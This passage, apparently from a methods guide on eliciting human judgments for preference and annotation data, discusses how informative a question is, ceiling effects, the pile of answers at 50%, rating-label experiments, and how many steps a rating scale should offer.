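The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is y − p. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since p is fixed, it equals the variance of y, which is p(1 − p). With N independent answers, the standard error of θ is about 1/√(Np(1 − p)).

| Probability of "yes" | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 156 |
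| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A question that 95% of people answer the same way therefore needs about five times as many answers as an evenly split one to estimate the log-odds equally precisely, and at 99% it needs about 25 times as many. The precision depends mostly on the number of rare answers. If 99% of people answer "yes", a hundred people will give about one "no", and a second "no" would change the estimated log-odds a great deal.

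These ratios hold only on the log-odds scale. If the designer wants to estimate p itself, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is smallest when p is near 0% or 100%. With a hundred answers, it is about five percentage points when p is 50% and one point when p is 99%. The argument for evenly split questions therefore applies to models that give each item a score on an unbounded scale.

Even there, a 50–50 split is a poor choice if the designer only needs to know which of two items people prefer. If 55% prefer the first, it takes about 400 answers to bring the standard error down to half the distance from 50%. If 80% prefer it, about seven are enough. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that scores are easier to learn from comparisons when the margins between items are wider and the comparisons connect the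 items better. If people compare films only with films and books only with books, the answers can't show how a film ranks against a book, however many there are.

### Why guessing doesn't help

An even split can also mean that everybody guessed, in which case the answers carry no more information than random clicks. The Fisher formula allows for this once the designer names a target x, such as a person's knowledge or an item's quality. The information about x is

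(dθ/dx)² × p(1 − p)

The first factor is the square of the rate at which the log-odds θ change with x. If people guess, θ is zero at every x, so this factor and the information are both zero, even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum. Repeating questions in the pilot reveals guessing, because people with firm but opposed views will give the same answer again, while people who guess will match their first answer only half the time.

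In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this distinction in a method for choosing questions one at a time. Their robot learned what a user wanted by showing two possible movements and asking which was better. Volume removal, a popular earlier method, selects the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most hypotheses about the user's preferences. It can select questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements would be a perfect question by this standard.

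They instead chose the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the user's preferences. Mutual information is high when the robot can't predict the answer (high entropy) but the user can answer confidently (low conditional entropy). Suppose two questions each have a 50% chance of either answer, so the entropy is 1 bit for both. If the user is indifferent whatever their preferences, the conditional entropy is also 1 bit and the answer gives no information about those preferences. If half the possible preferences lead firmly to one answer and half to the other, the conditional entropy is close to zero and the answer gives almost a full bit.

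With 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, the new method learned preferences faster than volume removal. The team also tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the new method's questions easier in all three tasks. The team compared the final learned behaviour only on the simulated tasks, where people preferred what the robot had learned from the new method's questions. The advantage may be smaller over an alternative less flawed than volume removal, since simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to the new method's questions than to randomly chosen ones.

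The designer can also use the method to decide when to stop. If each question imposes a burden, such as taking up the user's time, the robot should stop when even the best remaining question isn't valuable enough to justify it. As Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, the whole method depends on a mathematical model of how people choose. If people are less sure of their answers than the model assumes, the method will overestimate the value of its questions.

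### What selecting questions does to the sample

Questions chosen because they divide people are not typical of the questions the model will face. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are easy and 100 are contested, and a model predicts people's answers correctly 98% of the time on easy claims and 60% on contested ones. Its accuracy over all the claims is 94.2%. If the designer keeps all the contested claims but only 100 easy ones, the measured accuracy drops to 79%. Counting each easy claim nine times restores the right figure, though with a larger margin of error. It is safest to use the selected questions for training and set aside a random sample of all the questions for testing.

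Selecting questions from a small pilot also lets many through by chance. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 900 are easy, with 90% of people agreeing on each, and 100 are contested, with opinion evenly split. If the designer keeps every claim on which five pilot answers divide three to two, the selection will contain about 73 easy claims and 63 contested ones. Collecting a second round of answers to the selected claims would let the designer remove most of the easy ones.

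Reliability also depends on which items are selected. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that using more diverse faces increased the share of variance that raters have in common, as did asking for yes/no answers instead of ratings on a multi-point scale. A designer can therefore raise reliability by adding some obviously good and obviously bad items, without learning anything more about the rest. Reliabilities from two pilots are comparable only if both used the same items.

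### When the candidate answers are too alike

If people choose between texts, the designer has to select the texts as well as the question. Someone who wants a reply that draws on their religious faith can't express that preference if all the candidates are secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models by default produce candidates that are too similar to reveal such preferences.

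The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests to a chatbot. Each person saw 20 requests and chose among four replies to each. The team had selected two replies with opposite values and a balanced one by hand, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. The values came from two scales used in survey research, one running from traditional to secular and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their replies were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

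Ordinary sampling didn't produce enough variety. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. More random sampling didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four replies at once and make them represent diverse values, without naming any. The shares rose to 60% and 53%.

The difference carried over to training. The team took requests from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and had an AI judge pick the reply that better fitted a given value. They then fine-tuned models on these choices and compared them with the originals. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates won about half the comparisons, as they would by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the diverse candidates from a single model won around 70–90%. The experiment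 used no human preferences, and the same judge chose the training replies and scored the results, so it shows what a model can learn from each set of candidates but not whether people would like the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues used diverse candidates to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared the same candidates for each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about them. They can't do this with PRISM because it has only one annotator per request.

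A designer who already has human-written texts can select for variety instead. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes a procedure that picks Reddit comments of low, medium and high popularity and with different emotional tones. It rejects any comment whose similarity to another candidate is 0.8 or more, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

Variety has the same drawback here as in the choice of questions, because the candidate replies no longer resemble what a chatbot would normally write. A model trained on choices between religious and secular condolences may learn little about which of two similar drafts people prefer. In the first round of every conversation in Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues made three of the four replies diverse and kept the fourth ordinary.

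## Answers that pile up at the ends of a bounded scale

A bounded scale, such as 0 to 100% or one to five stars, has a lowest and a highest value. Even well-chosen questions can produce answers that pile up at one end. Easy questions in the slow-judgments project drew answers of 95–100%, and on many websites nearly every seller has close to five stars. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect when answers pile up at the top and a floor effect when they pile up at the bottom.

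### How a bound hides differences

On some scales the end is arbitrary. Someone who gives a film 100 out of 100 may later see a much better one and have no higher number to give it. Suppose enthusiasm for a film is normally distributed among viewers with a standard deviation of 20 points, and everyone whose enthusiasm goes past an end of the scale picks that end. Each row of this table compares two films whose average enthusiasm differs by 20 points.

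| Average enthusiasm | Answers of exactly 100 | Average answer | Answers needed, compared with an unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 70 | 1% and 7% | 50.0 and 69.4 | 1.0 times |
| 90 and 110 | 31% and 69% | 86.0 and 96.0 | 1.4 times |
| 130 and 150 | 93% and 99% | 99.4 and 99.96 | 16 times |

The last column shows how many answers it takes to tell the two films apart with the same certainty. In the middle row, the gap between the averages halves, but the number of answers needed rises only modestly because the answers also vary less. In the bottom row, nearly everyone answers 100 whichever film they saw, so the designer has to rely on the few who don't.

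A probability scale is different, because nothing can be more certain than 100%. But near its ends, the scale squeezes large differences in belief into a small space. If θ is the log-odds of a probability p, a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Suppose people's log-odds for a claim have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their probabilities then have a standard deviation of roughly 12.5 percentage points if they think the claim is about 50% likely, 2.4 points if they think it is about 95% likely, and half a point if they think it is about 99% likely. A scale with steps of five points will hide most of the variation in the last two cases.

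Answers between 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), because x² is never larger than x in that range. The limit is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 and 0.0475 when it is 0.95. Answers reach the limit only if every one is 0 or 1.

Training with squared error then does little to teach a model the differences that remain. If a model predicts 0.50 and the person answers 0.54, the squared error is 0.0016, the same as if the model predicts 0.95 and the person answers 0.99. In log-odds, though, the second gap is about ten times as wide (1.65 versus 0.16). It runs from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, while the first runs from even odds to 1.17 to 1. Log loss also penalizes the second gap more, but by a smaller ratio. Predicting 50% for an event with a 54% chance adds 0.005 bits to the expected loss, and predicting 95% for an event with a 99% chance adds 0.036 bits, nearly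 eight times as much.

People whose rewards depend on squared error face the same weak incentive. Someone who believes p and answers q has an expected error of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so a person who is 99% sure and answers 95% instead of thinking harder adds only 0.0016 to their expected error. That may not matter to a designer who only wants to know which claims people accept, but it matters a great deal if the claims are about accidents, where 99% means one failure in 100 and 95% means one in 20.

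### The pile at 50%

Probability answers can also pile up in the middle. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys in which people's probabilities for fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had a suspicious spike at 50. In two studies, they traced the spike to the open-ended format, in which people give their own number, and found that it vanished when the scale listed explicit options.

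The extra answers of 50 probably come from the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean they have no idea. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues report fewer 50s when the question asks about a percentage of a population. Readers of probabilities are prone to the same confusion, though in an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin found that this confusion affected numbers less than words (*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, 2021).

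How much harm this does depends on the question. If someone knows nothing about a true-or-false claim, 50% is a sensible probability, so "even chance" and "don't know" lead to the same answer. That may be why many people in the slow-judgments pilot chose 50% after five seconds even though they had 20 explicit options. For a rare event, 50% is far too high. If 82% of people put their chance of getting a disease at 10% on average, and the other 18% say 50% because they don't know, the overall average is 17.2%. A designer who took that average as people's real belief would conclude that they overestimate the risk much more than they do.

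A follow-up question can separate people who mean 50% from people who don't know. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. They concluded that 50% may mean not knowing, especially among people with less education or less skill with numbers, and that probabilities from people who didn't know were less valid. Deleting all the 50s would therefore remove people who meant 50%, and would remove more of some groups than of others.

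A designer can still estimate the size of the excess after the survey is over. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) addresses this problem. Suppose 23% of people answer 50, while about 5% answer 40 and another 5% answer 60. If a smooth curve would also put about 5% at 50, then about 18 of the 23 percentage points are excess. This calculation can correct an average or a histogram, but it can't show which individuals meant "don't know", so it is less useful for a model that predicts individual answers.

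### Labels that spread out the top

Ratings pile up most on websites where they affect somebody's income. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, cite studies in which almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged at least 4.5 stars out of five, and Uber drivers averaging 4.6 risked deactivation. They argue that the top rating has come to mean an acceptable experience, so the lower ratings express degrees of complaint.

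Garg and Johari tested whether different answer choices would change this, in a randomized trial on a large online market for freelance work. For 90 days in 2018, the platform added an optional question to the private ratings on the feedback form that clients saw when they closed a job. It assigned 15% of clients to each of six versions of the question and left 10% with the old form. Because of a bug, 1,086 clients saw more than one version. Excluding them left nearly 59,000 clients across the six versions.

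| Version | Question | Top answer | Average (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | How would you rate this freelancer overall? | 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | Same as Numeric | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Expectation | How did this freelancer compare to your expectations? | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |
| Average | How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
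| Average, no effect | Same, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | Same as Average | 3.78 |
| Average, random order | Same as Average | Same, in random order | 3.46 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5 out of 5, while none of the verbal versions had more than 35.8% of its ratings at the top. The Numeric and Adjectives versions asked exactly the same question, so the labels alone account for the difference. The promise that answers wouldn't affect the freelancer made no detectable difference, perhaps because clients already assumed the question was a test. In the random-order version, clients picked the first option 25.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an even split, so some of them clearly didn't read the whole list.

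Clients remained generous, rating more than 80% of freelancers "Above Average" or better when comparing them with past hires. But the verbal scales had three positive labels, so the designer could still distinguish among freelancers whom clients liked.

A wider spread of ratings could be mere noise, so Garg and Johari compared the ratings with rehiring. For each client's first job with a freelancer during the trial (125,386 jobs in all), they checked whether the client hired that freelancer again before the trial ended. The rehiring rate was 1.18 times the overall average after a top numeric rating and 1.56 times the average after "Best Freelancer I've Hired", which is about 32% higher. This comparison makes the verbal scale look somewhat better than it is, because freelancers who receive a label that clients give sparingly will normally be a better group than those who receive one given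 to four freelancers in five. The numeric scale was also informative, but at the lower end, since clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5. On the verbal scales, the rehiring rate declined more gradually from label to label.

### How fast a ranking becomes correct

To judge whole scales, Garg and Johari calculated how quickly each would put freelancers in the right order. Every label y gets a score φ(y), and the platform ranks freelancers by their average score. Let ρ(y|θ) be the probability that a freelancer of quality θ receives label y, and g(θ) how often such a freelancer gets rated. After k rounds, the ranking error shrinks roughly like e^(−rk), where

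r = min over neighbouring qualities θ₁, θ₂ of { min over a of [ g(θ₁) I(a|θ₁) + g(θ₂) I(a|θ₂) ] }

I(a|θ) = max over z of [ za − ln Σ ρ(y|θ) e^(zφ(y)) ]

I(a|θ) measures how quickly a freelancer of quality θ becomes unlikely to have an average score of a as ratings accumulate. Two freelancers can be ranked in the wrong order only if their averages meet, and the inner minimum occurs at the score where they are most likely to meet. The outer minimum is over pairs of neighbouring qualities and occurs at the pair that is hardest to tell apart, because that pair produces most of the remaining errors.

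With only two labels and equal rating frequencies, the formula becomes simple. If the better freelancer gets the top label with probability p₁ and the worse one with probability p₂,

r = −2 ln( √(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) )

Suppose raters using an inflated scale give the top label to the better of two freelancers 95% of the time and to the worse one 90% of the time. Then r is 0.0093, and in the long run the chance of ranking them wrongly halves with every 75 additional ratings per freelancer. If a more demanding top label lowers those rates to 50% and 25%, r is 0.069 and the chance halves with every 10 additional ratings per freelancer.

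In the trial, all five verbal versions had higher rates than the numeric one, and in simulated markets with 500 freelancers, ratings on the numeric scale took the longest to put the freelancers in the right order. The result depends on noisy estimates of quality. For each version, Garg and Johari estimated a freelancer's quality as the average rating from clients who had seen the other versions, using only freelancers with at least three such ratings. The quality estimates for the numeric scale therefore came entirely from verbal labels, which may have favoured the verbal scales.

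They also searched for the best score to attach to each label, instead of spacing the scores evenly, but this helped less than changing the labels. A separate experiment on Mechanical Turk measured both effects. About 500 people rated the English in ten short essays. Each person saw one of five sets of labels, and experts' scores served as the true quality.

| Labels | Rate r, evenly spaced scores | Rate r, best scores found |
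|---|---|---|
| Abysmal, Awful, Bad, Excellent, Phenomenal | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Awful, Poor, Fair, Great, Phenomenal | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Abysmal, Awful, Bad, Poor, Mediocre | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Abysmal, Poor, Mediocre, Good, Phenomenal | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Fair, Good, Great, Excellent, Phenomenal | 0.034 | 0.043 |

Better scores added at most 0.011, while the best labels had more than twice the rate of the worst. The mostly positive labels, which resemble those that worked well for freelancers, came last. The essays were spread evenly from very bad to very good, and this scale had no label for a bad one. It is harder to explain why a scale with no middle did best, or why two similar-looking sets of labels performed so differently. Garg and Johari say a designer couldn't have known this without an experiment.

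It is also uncertain how long good labels keep working. Ratings on the verbal scales did not visibly rise over the 90 days, whereas ratings on a new numeric scale on the same platform rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in its first three months in 2007. However, some clients who rated often gave higher ratings over time, at a pace that would add about a point after 100 ratings. The answers also had no consequences for freelancers, who would have a reason to ask for the top label if they did.

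### A slider with more room at the ends

A designer can also keep the numbers and change their spacing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, did this for 61,597 sentence pairs from SNLI. They asked crowd workers how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a formula turned the position x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000)))

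Equal movements of this slider produce equal changes in log-odds, so the distance from 99% to 99.9% is the same as from 50% to about 91%. Chen and colleagues chose it because psychologists had found that people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. In pilots, workers greatly underestimated the probability of events that were only slightly less likely than not, so the team used a different β for each half of the slider.

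Workers' answers varied widely within each of SNLI's three categories. Given a man singing into a microphone, they thought it 95% likely that he was performing a song, 15% likely that the song was special and meaningful, and 0.6% likely that he was singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, though SNLI labels all three continuations as neutral. The average answers were 93% for sentences that follow from the premise, 43% for neutral ones and 2% for contradictions.

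Some answers were probably more extreme than anyone's beliefs. The average answer for a race car going fast while in the pits was about 0.00003%. By the slider's formula, a slider that reaches that low leaves at most a fifth of its lower half for answers between 5% and 50%. Giving the ends more room leaves less for the middle, which is a bad choice if most items are uncertain.

Chen and colleagues report no test that isolates the effect of the slider, but they did compare probabilities with categories. A model trained on 55,517 pairs with slider answers reached a correlation of 0.63 with new slider answers. A model trained on roughly 500,000 pairs with category labels, each replaced by the average probability for its category, reached only 0.50, and training on both gave 0.66. The category model was at a disadvantage because the test used slider answers. An ordinary slider from 0 to 100 might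 also have done as well as the logistic one. Two of the three evaluation measures, squared error and ordinary correlation, would barely change if predictions improved at the ends of the scale. The third, rank correlation, gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as a step in the middle.

Averaging the percentages can also undo the benefit of a stretched scale. If one person answers 0.001% and another 1%, their average is about 0.5%, and it would barely change if the first person had said anything from 0% to 0.01%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.03%, which reflects both answers.

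### When the bounds do little harm

Many answers at the ends of a scale are what people meant. Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, had crowd workers judge how relevant 4,269 documents were to search topics, using a slider from 0 to 100. The workers chose 0 or 100 in 41% of their judgments. Roitero then asked how often they had needed a score beyond the ends of the scale.

Each task contained eight documents. A worker who gave a 0 to one document and then to another might have wanted to score the later one lower, and a worker who repeated a 100 might have wanted to go higher. This could have happened in 15,139 of 49,413 judgments, or 31%. To find out how often it did, Roitero checked whether the later document had a more extreme average score across all its judges, which was true for 15% of the 49,413 judgments. The figure was 9% when he used earlier data in which workers had judged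 the same documents on a scale with no upper limit. He concluded that the bounds restricted workers' scores in only about one case in ten.

Even 15% may be too high. It is half of the 15,139 suspicious cases, and chance alone would produce half if the documents were equally relevant and their average scores differed only because of noise. Most of the repeated end values (12,759) were zeros. A document about the wrong subject is irrelevant, and few searchers need to know which of two irrelevant documents is worse.

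In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues asked two cancer specialists for about a thousand probabilities, using a scale with both numbers and words but hardly any room near 0 and 1. The specialists never seemed to want such extreme values, and confirmed this when asked. A logistic slider would have given most of its length to probabilities they didn't use, although this was a sample of only two people giving rough first estimates.

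Sometimes the designer only cares about one end of the scale. Garg and Johari point out that a ride-hailing company may only want to find bad drivers, and that asking passengers to compare each driver with the average would put needless pressure on the other drivers. A scale on which nearly every trip gets the top rating may work well there, since a low rating stands out. They cite a study of eBay in which a seller's first negative feedback turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%.

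The pilot can show whether extreme answers are informative or the scale is hiding differences between items. If people give the same items 100 again weeks later, and later behave differently from people who answered 90, the 100s are informative. If people who answer 100 also say, when asked, that some of those items are much better than others, the scale is too short to record those differences. The designer can then add labels above the current top, ask for a quantity that has no upper limit, or have people compare the top items with each other.

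### Models for bounded answers

Some answers will pile up at the ends whatever the format, so the choice of model matters. The simplest approach is to convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit an ordinary regression. This gives differences near the ends their proper size but fails at exactly 0 and 1, where the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to replace each p with (p(n − 1) + 0.5)/n, where n is the number of answers. With 100 answers, a reply of 100% becomes 99.5%, or 5.3 in log-odds. With 10,000 answers, it becomes 99.995%, or 9.9, nearly twice as large only because the dataset is bigger. If a third of the answers are at the ends, this arbitrary adjustment can dominate the fit.

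Ordinal models avoid the problem by treating the options as ordered categories with unknown spacing. Each item has a position η on an unbounded scale, and thresholds c₁ < c₂ < … divide that scale into the available answers:

P(answer is option j or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(cⱼ − η)))

In this model, the top option covers everything above the last threshold. In the freelance trial, the top rating got 80.6% of answers without verbal labels, which puts the typical job 1.42 units above the last threshold, and 35.8% with them, which puts it 0.58 units below. The labels therefore raised the last threshold by at least two units and brought it much closer to the jobs that clients were rating. An ordinal model needs a reasonable number of answers in every category, so a designer with a 101-point slider would normally merge its values into about ten bins. The basic version also assumes that everyone uses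 the same thresholds.

For sliders, statisticians often use the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) describes the method that Chen and colleagues adapted. Each item gets a beta distribution with parameters α and β that both start at 1. Every answer s adds s to α and 1 − s to β. The item's score is the peak of the distribution, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), which equals the average of the answers. The distribution also provides a measure of uncertainty that designers can use to identify which items need more answers, but it depends only on the average and the number of answers. Ten answers of 50% give the same result as five of 0% and five of 100%, so the result doesn't show whether people disagree.

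A beta regression estimates the spread from the data instead, but a continuous distribution can't account for a third of the answers being exactly 100. Zero-one-inflated beta regression adds two separate probabilities, π₀ for an answer of exactly 0 and π₁ for an answer of exactly 1. The remaining answers follow a beta distribution with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less spread. The overall average is

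π₁ + (1 − π₀ − π₁)μ

This model suits cases in which answers at the ends of the scale have different causes from the rest, such as partisans who click 100 for any claim by their own side. But it gives each predictor three separate effects, on π₀, π₁ and μ. These effects may point in different directions, and they can't be estimated well from a small dataset.

Ordered beta regression, which Robert Kubinec proposed in 2022, uses one position η for everything. It has two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

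P(answer = 0) = σ(c₁ − η)

P(answer = 1) = σ(η − c₂)

Answers between the two ends follow a beta distribution with mean σ(η). Suppose the thresholds are −3 and 3. When η rises from 3 to 4, the average answer rises only from 97.4% to 99.4%, but the share of people who answer exactly 100% rises from 50% to 73%. That share carries most of the remaining information about the item, and a regression on the averages would largely miss it. But η controls both the share of end answers and the average of the rest, so the model fits poorly when more answers of 100% come with lower answers from everyone else.

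Each of these models needs an extra component to handle the pile at 50%. The designer can add a probability h that a person answers 50 because they don't know. The predicted share of answers at 50 is then h + (1 − h)f, where f is the share that the rest of the model predicts there. Round numbers cause similar spikes. In Roitero's data, 60% of the judgments were multiples of ten, including those at the ends of the scale. A smooth beta curve will fit such data badly between the spikes, a problem that an ordinal model with one bin around each multiple of ten avoids.

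If two people both answer 100, no model can tell from those answers alone who was more enthusiastic. It can only estimate who probably was, using other answers to the same item or the same people's answers to other items. If everyone gives every item 100, the model can't make that estimate either.

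## How many categories or steps to offer

A scale with few steps loses information even when answers are well spread across the steps, because people with slightly different judgments have to pick the same one. Adding steps reduces this loss, but people may be unable to make the finer distinctions.

### What grouping loses

Suppose people's judgments are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a scale sorts them into k groups. If a model replaces every judgment with the average of its group, it keeps this share of the variance:

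share kept = Σ pⱼmⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the fraction of judgments in group j, and mⱼ is their average. The rest is variance within the groups, which the answers don't show. Cox (1957) studied where to place the boundaries so that a few groups keep as much information as possible, and recommended values for the normal distribution. For two groups from a normal distribution, the best boundary is the mean. The upper half of the judgments averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.80 below, so the scale keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the variance.

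| Groups | Best boundaries, in standard deviations from the mean | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0, ±0.66, ±1.45 | 0.94 |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 0.96 |

The gain flattens because the variance within a group depends on the square of its width. Doubling the number of groups roughly halves their widths and so cuts the loss to about a quarter. But with ten groups the loss is only about 2%, so going to 20 can't recover more than that.

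Badly placed boundaries can lose more information than having too few steps. A five-step scale with boundaries at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, as on a website where 84% of ratings are five stars, keeps 47% of the variance. That is less than a yes/no question that splits people at the mean, because the scale loses the differences among the top 84%. Small misplacements do little harm. Five groups of equal size keep 90% of the variance, compared with 92% for five groups with the best possible boundaries. If most pilot answers fall on one step, changing the labels will usually help more than adding steps, because the wording of the labels moves the boundaries, as in the freelance trial.

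Noise makes extra steps even less useful. If a continuous answer and the latent judgment are jointly normal with correlation r, grouping the answer into steps multiplies r by the square root of the share of variance kept. With r = 0.7, a continuous answer explains 49% of the variance in the judgment, a yes/no answer 31%, a five-step answer 45% and a seven-step answer 47%. If a second person shares the same latent judgment and makes independent errors, the average of two five-step answers explains about 62%. Once a scale has five well-placed steps, adding a second person therefore helps far more than adding any number of steps.

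### How finely people can judge one thing

Psychologists in the 1950s measured how many levels people can tell apart in absolute judgment, which means placing one thing on a scale without another to compare it to. In one experiment, Irwin Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, and listeners identified each by a number and then learned the right answer. They never confused the tones when there were two or three and rarely did with four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. The mutual information between tone and answer rose with the number of tones and levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones without error.

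Miller (1956) collected such results in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* and used the term "channel capacity" for the level at which an observer's results flatten.

| What people judged | Capacity in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |

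Across all the attributes Miller listed, capacities ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 bits and averaged 2.6, or about 6.5 levels. Spreading the stimuli further apart hardly helped. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the result changed little. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another couldn't identify all ten in a single series.

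The pointer experiment, by Harold Hake and Wendell Garner, also tested the response format. Some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose only from the positions the pointer could take. The extra options barely changed the amount of information in the answers.

Many designers have taken these findings as a reason to use seven-point scales. Miller noted that Pollack's results supported that habit, at least for pitch, but at the end of the paper he withheld judgment about the number seven and suspected a coincidence. The experiments tested simple sensations with a right answer, and most opinions convey much less information than the capacities he listed. By the Gaussian formula, conveying 2.6 bits would require a correlation of about 0.99 between the answer and the judgment. The lower-bound estimate for film ratings was only a little over 0.8 bits. People's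 inconsistency, rather than their ability to tell levels apart, limits the information in ratings like these.

Capacity rose when the things being judged varied in more than one way. Judgments of a dot's position in a square carried 4.6 bits of information, compared with 3.25 for a pointer's position on a line. Judgments of pitch and loudness together carried 3.1 bits, compared with 2.5 for pitch alone. Both totals were less than the sum of the capacities for each dimension judged separately. Still, separate short scales for an essay's clarity and accuracy may give a designer more information than one long scale for quality. The gain will be smaller if clear essays also tend to be accurate, because the second rating will then mostly repeat the first.

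### Why the recommendations run from two steps to 25

Recommendations for how many options a rating scale should have range from two to 25, according to a review cited in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992). One reason is that researchers have optimised different things. For example, a yes/no question that each person answers the same way twice is perfectly reliable, but it carries at most 1 bit of information. Suppose instead that people have 20 equally common levels of judgment and answer on a 20-step scale, choosing the right step, the one above or the one below with equal probability. Their answers are slightly less reliable but carry about 2.7 bits.

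The number of categories that gives the most information can differ from the number that gives the most reliable ratings. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, report that Garner recommended more than 20 categories in 1960 to get the most information, while Green and Rao found little gain beyond six or seven in 1970. In the 1950s, A. W. Bendig studied reliability and found that agreement between a person's first and second ratings was about the same for scales of two to nine categories. Agreement between raters was also steady from three to nine categories, but reliability fell at 11.

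Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant, such as promptness of service, on scales of 11 different lengths. Each person rated all five on every scale, in an order that varied from person to person, and 129 of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. The table shows seven of the 11 scales. The second row gives the correlation between a person's combined score for the five aspects and their overall rating of the place from 0 to 100. The third row gives a t statistic for how clearly the combined scores separated the people with the highest overall ratings from those with the lowest.

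| Number of steps | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Separation of high and low raters (t) | 19.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.4 |

Scales with two to four steps did worst on all three measures, and results improved little beyond about seven steps. People liked the ten-point scale best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales. But the evidence for any exact number is weak. None of the differences in the second row was statistically significant, and the only significant differences in the third row were between the three-point scale and the nine-point and 101-point scales. The 101-point scale was significantly less consistent over time than those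 with eight or nine points. That might be because people wrote down a number for it but circled one on the others.

The design also made short scales look better than they would in many labelling tasks. Five yes/no answers add up to a total with six possible values, so the total is much finer than any single answer. A task that asks only one question about each item doesn't gain this precision. Even with many questions, though, very short scales do somewhat worse. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* simulated questionnaires with 30 questions and, according to a later review, found that four to seven options worked best.

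That review appears in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025). A Likert scale offers a few ordered options, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while a visual analogue scale is a line or slider, usually scored from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues simulated people whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1. They added a normally distributed error to each score and converted the result into an answer on a scale of 2 to 100 options with evenly spaced boundaries. When the size of the error didn't depend on the number of options, the answers tracked the true scores better as options were added, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten options, with no loss of accuracy on longer scales.

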